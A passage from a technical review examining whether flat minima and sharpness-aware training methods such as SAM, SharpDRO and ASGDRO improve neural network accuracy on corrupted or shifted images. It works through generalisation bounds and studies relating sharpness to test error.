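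target loss < highest training loss within radius γ + ½ × divergence + confidence term

where γ is the perturbation radius. A flat minimum brings the first term down to roughly the ordinary training loss and leaves the others unchanged.

The divergence is twice the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the source and the target. With several training domains, it is averaged over them. Heavy corruption can raise it to its maximum of 2. If a simple detector can separate all noisy images from all clean ones, the event "the image is noisy" has probability 0 under the source and 1 under the target, so half the divergence is 1. The bound then allows any loss, even for a network that the noise does not affect. Zou and colleagues' cells improve on this, because a change that stays inside a cell adds nothing to d.

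The confidence term is an even larger problem because it includes the logarithm of the number of balls of radius γ needed to cover the weight space, and that number grows exponentially with the number of weights. For a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights and 50,000 images, this part contributes about 18 even if the weight space is only twice as wide as γ. Reducing γ increases this contribution.

Cha and colleagues also assume that one labelling rule holds in every domain, which is reasonable for synthetic corruption. Zou and colleagues criticise the bound for adding little to earlier theory of domain shift and for not analysing the Hessian.

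### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Several newer bounds deal with either shift or sharpness, but not both. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, address source and target distributions that do not overlap. They argue that existing bounds become loose in this case and can't be estimated from samples. Their bound does not include sharpness. It measures shift with a form of optimal transport, which is based on the work needed to move one distribution onto the other, and they provide an algorithm for estimating the bound.

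*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) examines how much more likely a rare failure on the source can become on the target. Its bound works only if failures that are common on the target also occur on the source, which the paper acknowledges excludes most cases of practical interest. Severe noise would be one such case for a model trained on clean images. *ODD* (2025) bounds a particular classifier's error on the target and tests how often the bound fails, a test that the sharpness bounds have lacked. The failure rate stayed within the permitted level in most settings.

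Zhang and colleagues' sharpness-based bound expresses differences between data sets as multiplicative changes to a layer's weights, but they apply it to the gap between training images and new images from the same source. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses a bound that assumes training and test data share a distribution, although its training method is meant for unfamiliar domains. It notes this mismatch and gives an informal reason to expect the bound to help anyway. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) extends relative flatness, previously tested mostly on fully connected networks, to convolutional layers. This makes κ easier to measure in image classifiers but doesn't extend Theorem 3.4 to them.

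### Comparing two models

A smaller upper bound on loss does not imply a smaller loss, but a common mistake is to assume that it does. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), for example, derives a bound for test data from the training distribution that increases with sharpness, and concludes that flatter minima generalise better. This does not follow, because a flat model with an upper bound of 0.6 could have a loss of 0.5, while a sharp model with an upper bound of 0.9 could have a loss of 0.1.

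Some flat models do perform badly. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that, even for smooth convex losses with no shift, methods that seek flatness can generalise worse than ordinary gradient descent. In one of its constructions, some flat solutions overfit and others generalise well, so flatness can't be used to distinguish them. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) shows, for the networks it studies, that a bound covering every minimum with a Hessian trace below a given threshold becomes uninformative once that threshold is high enough.

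A bound can still guarantee that a model transfers well if all the bound's terms are small. For Zou and colleagues' bound, this requires a low training loss, few images crossing between cells, a small ε and many more images than cells. Flatness helps with only one of these. The flat model's limit of 0.6 would prove it better only if the sharp model's loss on the shifted data were above 0.6. Checking this normally requires labelled images from the shifted distribution, which could be used to test both models directly.

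## Training for a flat loss surface on corrupted images

A more direct test of the flatness argument is to train one network for a flat loss surface and another in the ordinary way, then compare their accuracy on corrupted images. The results depend heavily on which images are used to flatten the loss surface.

### SAM's two-step update

SAM finds nearby weights with a high loss by taking a single uphill step, the cheapest of the searches described earlier. Foret and colleagues compute each update as follows:

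1. Take a batch of images and compute the gradient g of their loss at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill to w + e, where e = rho × g/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient at w + e.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary training step from there, using the gradient from step 3.

The small network used earlier to explain rescaling, with output w₁w₂x and loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², shows how SAM leads to flatter minima. Every pair of weights with product 1 is a minimum. Ordinary training stops at whichever one it reaches, for example (2, 0.5), but SAM keeps moving. With rho = 0.05, the gradient in step 3 near this point is about (0.057, 0.209) if the product is slightly above 1 and (−0.046, −0.204) if it is slightly below. Steps from the two sides mostly cancel, leaving a small drift along the valley towards (1, 1), where the top eigenvalue is 2 instead of 4.25. The network computes the same function at both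 points, so in this case the flatter minimum is no more accurate.

The exact derivative of SAM's objective includes a term for how the perturbation e changes with the weights w. Foret and colleagues dropped this term to save computation. When they put it back in an initial experiment, the results got worse.

SAM calculates the gradient twice per update, so training takes roughly twice as much computation. To make the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues also trained the ordinary networks for twice as many epochs and used the better of the two results. They chose rho from six values between 0.01 and 0.5 and found that 0.05 was a good default. On clean test images, SAM reduced the error of a Wide ResNet-28-10 from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100.

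### GroupDRO and SharpDRO

SAM lowers an average over the training images, so rare images have little influence on it. GroupDRO addresses this by minimising the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

GroupDRO loss = max over groups of (average loss in the group)

For example, suppose heavily corrupted images make up 0.3% of the training set and have a loss of 1.0, while the rest have a loss of 0.2. A change in the weights that halves the first loss but raises the second to 0.21 would be worse under ERM, because the average loss would rise by about 0.008. It would be better under GroupDRO, because the worst group's loss would fall from 1.0 to 0.5. Switching abruptly between groups makes training unstable, so in practice GroupDRO gives each group a priority, with the priorities adding up to 1, and raises the priority of groups with high losses.

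SharpDRO, the method of Huang and colleagues, adds a sharpness penalty on the same worst-off data. The penalty is L(w + e) − L(w), so adding it to the loss gives

L(w) + [L(w + e) − L(w)] = L(w + e)

The ordinary loss cancels, and SharpDRO amounts to SAM applied to reweighted data. When the training images have severity labels, each update has four steps:

1. Compute the loss at each severity with the current weights.
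2. Raise the priority of the severities with high losses.
3. Shift the weights uphill on the reweighted loss, with rho = 0.05.
4. Compute the gradient of the reweighted loss at the shifted weights, and use it to update the original ones.

Like SAM, this takes two backward passes. Huang and colleagues measured almost the same training time for both methods. (Their formulas disagree about the exact form of the shift, as described earlier.)

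They also prove that the algorithm converges, but the theorem concerns the training loss of the worst group, not accuracy on new images. With their learning rate of 0.03, the theorem applies only if the curvature of the loss never exceeds about 0.26. This condition is strict, since Yao and colleagues measured a top eigenvalue of 0.64 even for a small network trained with small batches.

### Finding damaged images without labels

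Photographs rarely come with a label for how severely they are corrupted, so the second version of SharpDRO estimates which images are most affected. It records the network's confidence in its top class for each image, shifts the weights in the direction that increases the loss, and records the confidence again. An image's score is the fall in confidence, and its priority is that score divided by the average score. If shifting the weights lowers the confidence on one image from 0.95 to 0.93 and on another from 0.80 to 0.62, the scores are 0.02 and 0.18. Their average is 0.10, so the priorities are 0.2 and 1.8. The sharpness calculation already uses both sets of predictions, so the scores require almost no extra computation.

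This score can fail on images that the network already misclassifies. The shift raises the loss, generally by lowering the probability of the correct class. If the network's top class is wrong, its confidence in that class may rise, which makes the score negative. A confidently misclassified image could therefore get the lowest priority despite having the highest loss. Huang and colleagues' formulas do not rule out negative priorities. The problem should shrink as the network learns to fit its training images, and the scores did tend to increase with severity, as described earlier.

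### Accuracy at each severity

The main experiments compare SharpDRO with ERM, GroupDRO and two methods for learning patterns common to all groups. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns features on which the same final classifier works best in every group, and risk extrapolation (REx) penalises differences in loss between groups. The table gives percentage test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise. The SAM row comes from a separate experiment in which Huang and colleagues tested what each part of SharpDRO contributes.

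| Method | Severity 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.9 | 89.2 | 86.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 78.8 |
| IRM | 91.8 | 90.3 | 89.5 | 86.7 | 81.8 | 80.0 |
| REx | 91.3 | 89.5 | 88.1 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 80.5 |
| GroupDRO | 90.2 | 89.1 | 88.4 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 78.2 |
| SAM on all images | 93.2 | 90.5 | 87.6 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 75.4 |
| SharpDRO | 92.9 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 84.7 |

In the main comparison, which leaves out SAM, SharpDRO is more accurate than the next best method by 1.1 points on clean images (92.9% against 91.8%) and by 4.2 points at severity 5 (84.7% against 80.5%). It also beats ERM by 2 points on clean images, so the emphasis on corrupted images did not reduce accuracy on clean ones.

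That 4.2-point lead is the largest of the twelve that Huang and colleagues report for severity 5 with known labels. The next table gives SharpDRO's accuracy in each case, with its lead over the best competing method in brackets. ImageNet30 is a set of 30 ImageNet classes.

| Data | Gaussian noise | JPEG compression | Snow | Shot noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7 (+4.2) | 84.5 (+2.4) | 84.3 (+0.8) | 83.3 (+2.8) |
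| CIFAR-100 | 53.8 (+2.3) | 55.3 (+2.2) | 59.2 (+1.1) | 51.6 (+2.3) |
| ImageNet30 | 68.7 (+2.4) | 82.1 (+3.0) | 79.5 (+2.9) | 67.9 (+2.5) |

The average lead is 2.4 points. Across all severities, SharpDRO comes first in 68 of 72 comparisons, and the four exceptions are all on CIFAR-10 with snow or shot noise. For one of them, snow at severity 4, the table shows SharpDRO's 87.9% in bold as the best result, although REx scored 88.6%.

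Huang and colleagues say that SharpDRO's advantage grows as the corruption becomes more severe. The advantage is larger at severity 5 than on clean images in nine of the twelve cases, but it does not grow consistently. On CIFAR-100 with Gaussian noise, for instance, it is 3.0 points on clean images, 6.4 at severity 2 and 2.3 at severity 5.

Without severity labels, SharpDRO reaches 84.3% accuracy at severity 5 of Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, 0.4 points less than with them. At severity 5, it is more accurate than JTT and EIIL, which also do without labels, in all twelve cases, by 0.6 to 5.1 points. In five of the twelve, it is also more accurate than the version with labels. Either the confidence score carries useful information that the severity label lacks, or differences of up to about 1.5 points can arise by chance.

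### Flattening the loss for the wrong images

Applied to all the training images, SAM gave the best accuracy on clean images and the worst at severity 5. It beat ERM by 2.3 points on clean images and 1.2 at severity 2, but was 3.8 points behind at severity 3 and 3.4 behind at severity 5. If the test images had the same mix of severities as the training images, SAM would score about 90.2% and ERM 89.0%, so SAM would improve average accuracy while lowering it on the rare, severely corrupted images.

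In this experiment, neither part of SharpDRO helps on its own at severity 5. GroupDRO scores 0.6 points below ERM, and SAM scores 3.4 points below. The benefit comes from applying both to the same images. SharpDRO does this and scores 84.7%, about 10 points above the 74.8% expected if the two effects simply added up.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the common images dominate SAM's estimate of sharpness. This is consistent with how rare severity 5 images are. A batch of 128 images would contain 0.4 of them on average, and about two-thirds of batches would contain none, so SAM's uphill step would depend almost entirely on clean and lightly damaged images.

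This explains why SAM might not help at severity 5, but not why it does worse than ERM. SAM may make unusual examples harder to fit. Foret and colleagues found that SAM protects networks against wrong training labels about as well as methods designed for that purpose. Mislabelled and severely damaged images both differ from most of the training set, so a method that resists learning from mislabelled images may also learn less from damaged ones. Tracking the training loss on severity 5 images under SAM and ERM would test this.

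Too little regularisation probably explains GroupDRO's weak result. Sagawa and colleagues, who adapted the method to large neural networks, found that it needs strong regularisation. A large network can fit every training group almost perfectly, and once all the losses are near zero, giving priority to the worst group makes little difference. SharpDRO's penalty makes it harder for the loss on that group to fall to near zero. Huang and colleagues used the same moderate weight decay throughout, so it is unclear whether GroupDRO would have matched SharpDRO with much stronger weight decay.

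The comparison also covers only CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, and its table doesn't report variation between runs. The paper's preprint excludes SAM from the main comparison because SAM is less accurate than ERM on shifted data, while the version published at CVPR describes SAM's accuracy on shifted data as "limited" and cites the SWAD paper.

### The effect of rho

Huang and colleagues also trained SharpDRO with rho set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. Larger values improved accuracy on severely corrupted images and reduced it on mildly corrupted ones. The researchers suggest that generalising from a few difficult images requires exploring a wide neighbourhood, which is too wide for easy images. They recommend a large rho for small, difficult datasets.

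A SAM-style method that uses one rho for all images therefore cannot have the best value for every severity. Anyone following the recommendation would also need severely corrupted images, separate from the final test images, to choose rho. The results in the tables avoid this problem because they use 0.05, the value Foret and colleagues had recommended.

### How reliable the SharpDRO results are

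The accuracies come with standard deviations over three runs, nearly all between 0.01 and 0.04. The tables are captioned only as "accuracy (%) with standard deviations", which leaves the unit of the deviations unclear. If they are in percentage points, they amount to one to four images in CIFAR-10's test set of 10,000, and separately trained networks would hardly ever agree so closely. Foret and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.1 points over five runs on CIFAR-10, which implies a standard deviation of around 0.1, even though their networks made far fewer errors and so had less room to vary.

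It seems impossible for the ImageNet30 standard deviations to be in percentage points. The standard test set has 3,000 images, so one image changes accuracy by 0.033 points. The smallest nonzero standard deviation over three runs, when two agree and the third differs by one image, is therefore about 0.02, but many of the entries are 0.01.

The deviations may instead be fractions, so that 0.01 means one percentage point. Then SharpDRO's lead of 4.2 points at severity 5 of Gaussian noise is still about three times its standard error, but its lead of 0.8 points for snow is half its standard error and could easily be chance. These standard errors are rough because they come from just three runs. The consistent direction across datasets is better evidence than any single deviation.

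SharpDRO also used more computation than most of the methods it was compared with. Huang and colleagues trained every method for 200 epochs, but SharpDRO computes two gradients per update while ERM computes one. Foret and colleagues found that doubling the number of epochs generally made little difference, but the exceptions included networks previously trained for only 200 epochs. SAM used the same extra computation as SharpDRO and still did badly at severity 5, so computing two gradients per update is not enough to do well there. Training ERM and GroupDRO for 400 epochs would show how much of SharpDRO's lead comes from the extra computation.

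The largest limit on these results is that the training set already contains every severity in the test set. The results therefore show only that SharpDRO learns better from rare examples of a known kind of corruption. A network trained with SharpDRO on Gaussian noise might do no better than ERM on foggy images, which Huang and colleagues do not test. A camera maker with a few very noisy photographs from its own sensor could still benefit from SharpDRO.

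### SAM on corruptions absent from training

Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021) provide a better test of unfamiliar damage in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*. They trained ResNets, vision transformers (ViTs) and MLP-Mixers on ordinary ImageNet photographs with only basic preprocessing, then tested them on ImageNet-C. ViTs cut an image into patches and relate the patches through a mechanism called attention, which MLP-Mixers replace with simpler fully connected layers. The last column of the table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by accuracy on clean images.

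| Network and training | Top Hessian eigenvalue | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 179.8 | 78.5% | 50.0% | 64% |
| ResNet-152, SAM | 42.0 | 79.3% | 52.2% | 66% |
| ViT-B/16, ordinary | 738.8 | 74.6% | 46.6% | 62% |
| ViT-B/16, SAM | 20.9 | 79.9% | 56.5% | 71% |
| Mixer-B/16, ordinary | 1644.4 | 66.4% | 33.8% | 51% |
| Mixer-B/16, SAM | 22.5 | 77.4% | 48.8% | 63% |

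SAM made all three networks flatter and more accurate on corrupted images. The vision transformer gained 9.9 points on ImageNet-C and 5.3 on clean images. All six ResNets and all six vision transformers in the study gained more on ImageNet-C than on clean images. Among networks of the same type, larger ones tended to gain more. ResNets gained least, which Chen and colleagues attribute to convolution already building in useful assumptions about images, such as the importance of neighbouring pixels.

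The comparison with ordinary training is mostly fair, although SAM again used about twice the computation. Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate, weight decay and dropout without SAM and kept the same settings when they added it, which if anything favours the ordinary networks. They also observed that SAM and strong augmentation both smooth the average loss surface, so SAM might add less to a network already trained with strong augmentation.

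Flatness does not correctly rank the architectures by accuracy on corrupted images. The SAM-trained Mixer's top eigenvalue is about an eighth of the ordinary ResNet's, but its accuracy on ImageNet-C is 1.2 points lower. Comparing sharpness across architectures has no clear geometric meaning, as Andriushchenko and colleagues argued, so this result is weak evidence against the flatness argument. Still, the top eigenvalue would be a poor guide for choosing between a Mixer and a ResNet.

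These gains contrast with SAM's poor result in the SharpDRO experiments, possibly because Chen and colleagues trained their networks without corrupted images. In Huang and colleagues' mixture, ERM could learn from a few thousand images at severities 3 to 5, and SAM may have given up some of that learning to get a better average. SAM could then improve robustness to corruptions that are absent from training but weaken it for those that are present but rare. The architectures and datasets also differ, so confirming this would require repeating both experiments on the same network. The single ImageNet-C average that Chen and colleagues report could also hide a weaker result at severity 5.

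### New domains and rare groups

SWAD finds flatter regions by averaging the network's weights over many consecutive steps of a single training run, rather than by searching for a worst weight change. It uses the loss on held-out images from the training domains to decide when to start and stop averaging. This should move the network away from steep sides of the valley, like the weight averaging that He and colleagues studied. Cha and colleagues report that SWAD outperformed existing methods on five benchmarks whose test domain is missing from training, and that combining it with some of those methods improved the results further. They also found that Mixup and the similar CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, do not reliably help on new domains, though they work well on familiar ones. The benchmarks involve changes such as a move from photographs to sketches, so the results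 are better evidence that flatness helps under shift in general than that it helps under noise or blur.

The closest independent counterpart to SharpDRO is ASGDRO, which Kim, Lim and Song (2022) introduced in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*. It combines GroupDRO with ASAM, a version of SAM that uses adaptive sharpness. They tested it on subpopulation shift, where the groups in the test data also occur in training but in different proportions. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water, while the rare groups have the opposite backgrounds. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

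| Dataset | ERM | ASAM | GroupDRO | ASGDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST digits | 0.0 | 34.1 | 68.6 | 74.2 |
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 72.4 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| CelebA faces | 47.8 | 43.3 | 87.2 | 90.0 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 56.0 | 61.6 | 70.0 | 71.4 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 67.9 | 68.6 | 77.7 | 79.0 |

Adding flatness to GroupDRO helps on all five datasets, by 0.4 to 5.6 points. But most of the improvement over ERM comes from GroupDRO itself, which contributed much less in the SharpDRO experiments. There, GroupDRO beat ERM at severity 5 in ten of the twelve cases with known labels, but its lead over all twelve averaged only 0.8 points, compared with 3.7 for SharpDRO. Flattening the loss on all the data reduces worst-group accuracy only on CelebA. Kim and colleagues took the ERM and GroupDRO figures from earlier papers and give no standard deviations for this table,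 so the smallest gains may not be meaningful.

They also made a dataset in which both the colour and the shape of a digit identify its class, while the position of a white box is misleading. When they removed the colour and the box at test time, accuracy was 57.4% with ERM, 57.1% with ASAM, 61.4% with GroupDRO and 69.2% with ASGDRO, though ASGDRO's result varied by about 6 points between runs. They conclude that flatness across groups helps a network learn several useful features instead of relying on one. This could matter for corrupted images, because blur can erase texture while leaving overall shape visible.

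ASGDRO also casts doubt on Huang and colleagues' explanation for SAM's failure. Like SAM, ASGDRO uses the average loss over all the data for its uphill step, so common examples dominate that step. Only its downhill step prioritises the worst group. Kim and colleagues chose this design because losses can differ greatly between groups, making separate sharpness estimates hard to compare. If ASGDRO also worked on Huang and colleagues' mixture of corrupted images, SAM's weakness there would probably come from its downhill step.

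Kim and colleagues measured the Hessian on Waterbirds and found that flatness can differ between groups. The top eigenvalue for the rare groups was 4,894 with ERM and 5,475 with ASAM, so training for flatness on all the data left the loss surface slightly sharper for those groups. GroupDRO, which has no sharpness penalty, reduced the eigenvalue to 447, and ASGDRO reduced it to 342. Despite the sharper surface, ASAM's worst-group accuracy was 8.7 points higher than ERM's.

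## Evidence that sharpness does not predict accuracy on shifted data

Methods like SAM change more about a network than its sharpness, so a gain in accuracy from them doesn't show that flat networks do better in general. Andriushchenko and colleagues instead measured the sharpness of several hundred trained networks on ordinary training data and checked whether the flatter ones made fewer errors on shifted data. The flatter networks often did no better, and sometimes did worse.

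By contrast, Jiang and colleagues had compared 40 possible predictors of test performance in 2020 and found some sharpness measures among the best. But they used small convolutional networks and small datasets, and their test images came from the same source as the training images.

### Two hypotheses and a rank correlation

Andriushchenko and colleagues test a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and test error are highly correlated, and a weak one, that the flattest models generalise well. They measure correlation with Kendall's τ, which is based on how often the sharper of two models also has the higher test error.

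τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Take four models:

| Model | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6% |
| B | 2 | 7% |
| C | 3 | 3% |
| D | 4 | 4% |

Sharpness and error rank two of the six pairs, A–B and C–D, in the same order and the other four in opposite orders, so τ is (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33. These models are also evidence against the weak hypothesis, because the flattest, A, has the second-highest error.

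The value of τ runs from −1 to 1, and the share of pairs that agree is (1 + τ)/2. A τ of 0.3 therefore means that the sharper model is worse in 65% of pairs. With 50 models and no real relation, chance alone puts τ between about −0.19 and 0.19 in 95% of cases.

They mainly measure worst-case adaptive sharpness under an ℓ∞ limit, which earlier work had suggested was one of the most promising measures. They compute it with and without logit normalisation, the correction for confidence. They also report average sharpness and results at several perturbation radii.

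### Vision transformers and CLIP models on ImageNet

The first pool contains 56 vision transformers of one size, ViT-B/16, that Steiner and colleagues trained on ImageNet. The models cover every combination of seven augmentation settings, two strengths of weight decay, two learning rates for a final round of training, and training with or without dropout and stochastic depth (which randomly skips layers). Their test errors range from 21.8% to 37.2%, so there is plenty of variation to predict. A second pool of 54 models had the same settings but were first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset.

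The third pool contains 72 models. One is the original CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions from the web. The other 71 are versions of CLIP that Wortsman and colleagues had fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen training settings.

The shifted test sets contain real changes of content rather than synthetic corruption. ImageNet-R has paintings, toys and other renditions of objects; ImageNet-Sketch has drawings; ImageNet-A has photographs selected because classifiers mislabel them; and ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. The table gives τ for the main measure at a radius of 0.002.

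| Models | Logit normalisation | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViTs, ImageNet only | Yes | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| ViTs, ImageNet only | No | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.41 | −0.45 |
| ViTs, ImageNet-21k first | Yes | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.44 |
| ViTs, ImageNet-21k first | No | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
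| CLIP | Yes | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| CLIP | No | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.58 | −0.51 |

No value here substantially supports the strong hypothesis, and many are strong evidence against it. In the first pool, sharpness with logit normalisation mostly separated models with dropout and stochastic depth from those without, but the two clusters did not differ consistently in test error. Within each cluster, models with stronger weight decay fairly consistently had lower error on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, but sharpness did not reflect this difference.

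Average adaptive sharpness with logit normalisation did better than the other measures in the first pool, with a τ of 0.42 to 0.46 on ImageNet and 0.29 to 0.43 on the four shifted sets. This moderate correlation is in the direction the flatness argument predicts, and it doesn't fit well with the paper's summary that none of the settings supports either hypothesis. But on every shifted set, some models with low sharpness still had high errors. The positive correlation also disappeared in the second pool, where τ for the same measure was between −0.06 and −0.25 on the shifted sets. Someone choosing a measure in advance could not have known that it would work in only one pool.

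Across the combined pools, the models pretrained on ImageNet-21k generalise better than the rest but have significantly higher worst-case sharpness.

### Learning rates and pretrained features

The CLIP models give the clearest evidence against the claim that flatter minima generalise better to shifted data. Across both kinds of sharpness, three radii, and measurements with and without logit normalisation, τ on the four shifted sets is negative in 44 of 48 cases. All four exceptions use average sharpness at the largest radius.

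Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Large learning rates tend to lead to flatter minima because large steps overshoot sharp ones. Along a direction with curvature h, a gradient step with learning rate r multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − rh. If h is greater than 2/r, every step overshoots by more than the last, and training cannot settle there. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore rules out curvatures above 20, and a rate of 0.01 rules out those above 200. Real training is noisier, and the calculation applies to plain curvature rather than adaptive sharpness, but adaptive sharpness also fell as the learning rate rose in the CLIP models and in the CIFAR-10 networks described below.

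A large learning rate often helps a network that starts from random weights. Fine-tuning CLIP is different because its features come from far more varied images than ImageNet contains and already work well on sketches and paintings. Small learning rates preserve these features, but large ones overwrite them and so produce models that are less accurate on shifted images, even though they are flatter. Accuracy on ImageNet itself hardly suffers, because every model has just been trained on that kind of image.

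This account fits the pattern, but it is a hypothesis. One direct test would be to fine-tune many CLIP models at the same learning rate and check whether sharpness still predicted accuracy on shifted data. The existing models don't fall into clear enough groups for this test. If the account is right, the CLIP result shows that flatness can accompany harmful changes to a model's features, but we would still not know whether flatness helps among models whose features have changed equally.

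### Fifty language models that differ only in their random seed

One pool of text models avoids the problem of learning rates because the models differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. McCoy and colleagues had created the pool by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, 100 times on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Andriushchenko and colleagues picked 50 of these models at random.

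The shifted test, HANS, uses sentence pairs for which shortcuts such as matching words give the wrong answer. For example, "The nurse thanked the dentist" does not follow from "The dentist thanked the nurse", although both sentences use the same words. All the models do about equally well on MNLI, but their error rates on this kind of pair range from 45% to 95%.

At the smallest radius, τ for the main measure was 0.04 on MNLI and between −0.24 and −0.07 on three parts of HANS. Most of these values are small enough to be chance. Average sharpness gave values further from zero, mostly in the opposite direction to the one expected if flatter minima generalise better. The lowest was −0.58, on the word-overlap part of HANS, where the sharper model was more accurate in 79% of model pairs. Differences in learning rate cannot explain this, but it is the most extreme of 36 values for HANS, so it would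 need confirming on the 50 models left out.

### Networks trained to a minimum on CIFAR-10

The use of transformers, the size of the datasets, or stopping training well short of a minimum, where worst-case sharpness partly reflects the slope of the loss, might have hidden a real relation in these experiments. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They varied the learning rate by a factor of 100 and used either ordinary training or SAM with one of two radii. Each network had a 50% chance of training with Mixup and a 50% chance of training with RandAugment, which applies random distortions to the images. They kept only the networks with at most 1% training error.

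This is also their only experiment on common corruptions. The table gives τ for the main measure at its smallest radius.

| Networks | Logit normalisation | Clean test images | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-18 | No | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| Vision transformer | Yes | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| Vision transformer | No | −0.68 | −0.63 |

Among ResNets with the same combination of Mixup and augmentation, sharper networks had clearly higher clean test error, but this relation did not hold across groups. The same thing could happen with the four models in the earlier example if A and B were trained without augmentation and C and D with it. Within each pair the sharper model is less accurate, but augmentation makes C and D sharper and more accurate than A and B, so τ for all four is negative.

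Confidence probably explains part of the reversal in the real networks. Mixup blends labels as well as images, which makes a network less confident on ordinary training images and so raises its measured sharpness. Logit normalisation removes much of this effect, which fits the change in τ from −0.36 to 0.30.

On corrupted images the groups overlapped and the pattern was less clear. The tables cover twelve definitions of sharpness at four radii each. For ResNets on CIFAR-10-C, 24 of the 48 values of τ are positive, 23 are negative and one is zero, and they range from −0.62 to 0.24. All 16 values for plain sharpness are positive, although the adaptive measures were supposed to improve on it. The highest is 0.24, which means the sharper network does worse in 62% of pairs, and this relationship is too weak to be much use for choosing a network.

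For the vision transformers, 47 of the 48 values on CIFAR-10-C are negative and the other is 0.08. Networks whose sharpness differed tenfold could have the same test error. The results did not support the weak hypothesis either. The flattest vision transformers never had the lowest error. The flattest ResNets did under only a few definitions of sharpness, and others that were nearly as flat had much higher error.

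### A model where the right measure depends on the data

Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that no single definition of sharpness can work for all data. They use a diagonal linear network, a model small enough to solve by hand. It has two weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, for each input xᵢ, and its output is the sum of all the uᵢvᵢxᵢ, so the weights affect the output only through the products βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ.

Suppose the network fits its training data perfectly and the loss is half the mean squared error. If the inputs have a mean square of 1 and are uncorrelated, the Hessian splits into a separate block for each input, with rows (vᵢ², uᵢvᵢ) and (uᵢvᵢ, uᵢ²). To remove the effect of rescaling, multiply the allowed shift in uᵢ by √(|uᵢ|/|vᵢ|) and the allowed shift in vᵢ by √(|vᵢ|/|uᵢ|). (The paper prints these factors the other way round, but its result needs them in this order.) Every entry in the block then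 has size |βᵢ|, and the eigenvalues are 2|βᵢ| and 0. The trace adds these up and the top eigenvalue picks out the largest, so for small rho

average sharpness ≈ rho² × (|β₁| + |β₂| + …)

worst-case sharpness ≈ rho² × the largest |βᵢ|

The sum is the ℓ1 norm of β, and the maximum is its ℓ∞ norm. A low ℓ1 norm favours solutions that use few inputs, while a low ℓ∞ norm favours those that spread weight evenly across inputs.

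For example, take three training examples with inputs (1, 1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, 1), each with the label 1. At least two solutions fit them perfectly:

| Solution | β | Average sharpness / rho² | Worst-case sharpness / rho² | Output for (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |

The sparse solution is flatter by the average measure and the even one by the worst-case measure. On a new input such as (1, 1, 1, 1) they disagree, and the training data can't show which is right. If the label really depends on the first input alone, average sharpness picks the better model. If it depends equally on all four, worst-case sharpness does. (The even solution's worst-case value is 0.67, not 0.5, because these inputs are correlated. Some correlation is unavoidable here, since with uncorrelated inputs only one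 β would fit and there would be nothing to choose between.)

Andriushchenko and colleagues confirmed the point by training 200 such networks on a problem where 90% of the 200 inputs were irrelevant. Average adaptive sharpness predicted the test loss well (τ around 0.8), but the worst-case measure could rank the networks in the opposite order.

The argument does not rule out a sharpness measure that works on photographs. But finding one would require knowing what kind of solution generalises on photographs, and in this example someone who knew that could look at β instead of measuring sharpness.

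### Later studies

The closest later study, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable to sharpness. The researchers trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with many settings. They computed dozens of measures from the clean training data and used each one to choose a network. They then calculated the chosen network's gap, which is its training accuracy minus its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C or CIFAR-10-P, a companion set of gradually changing image sequences.

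Each measure's score is its normalised regret, which is 0 if the network chosen using that measure has the smallest gap and 1 if it has the largest. The table shows averages over 26 sets of candidate networks.

| Basis for choosing a network | Normalised regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness scaled to the size of the weights | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 |
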